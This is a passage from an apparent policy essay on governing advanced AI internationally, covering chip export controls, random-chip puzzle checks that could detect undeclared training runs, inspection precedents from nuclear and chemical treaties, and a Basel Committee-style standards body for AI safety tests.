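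The chip trade is unusually easy to control. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could also look for undeclared training runs without learning what the computers are doing. They would send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not return a solution in time might be busy with such a run. If an undeclared run occupied 5% of a data centre's chips, testing 100 random chips would include at least one from the run more than 99% of the time. If it occupied 1%, the chance would be about 63%. The method works only in data centres that the inspectors know about.

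Nuclear inspection is an uncomfortable precedent, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept it, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. In AI, the United States and China are in the position of those five. Requiring a certificate to buy chips would persuade states that have to import them to accept supervision, but the United States designs the leading chips and would not need a certificate to get them.

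The United States has kept exceptions even when it has accepted inspectors. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it insisted that no samples taken by inspectors in the United States be sent to foreign laboratories for analysis. The law implementing the treaty also lets the president refuse an inspection for national security reasons. Congress would probably ask for similar limits on model weights.

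### A standards body

The Basel Committee requires the least of governments. Central bankers from a group of rich countries founded it in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and caused losses abroad. Its standards have no legal force until its members turn them into national law. An AI version could begin with the standards that Britain's institute is to publish, and the United States could join without giving anyone authority over its companies. If the work stayed with the existing network of safety institutes, the administration's objection to new oversight bodies might not apply.

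The disadvantage is that members can wait for each other to act. According to the ECB, the European Commission has postponed the Basel rules on banks' trading risks until January 2027 because it did not know whether other countries would apply them. It has also consulted on softening their effect on EU banks for the following three years. A delay of a year or two is tolerable for capital rules, which banks have to meet for decades. But by the time the last large member adopts an AI standard written in 2027, developers might no longer sell the models its tests were designed for.

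Standards can lead to supervision, but in banking this happened slowly. The Basel Committee took 14 years to agree on its first common capital rules, in 1988, and the ECB began supervising banks 26 years later. The ECB could then compare German and Italian banks because both already calculated their capital in roughly the same way. If safety institutes agreed on how to run and report a test, a later supervisor would have the same advantage. The institutes could start before any government had decided whether to create a supervisor.
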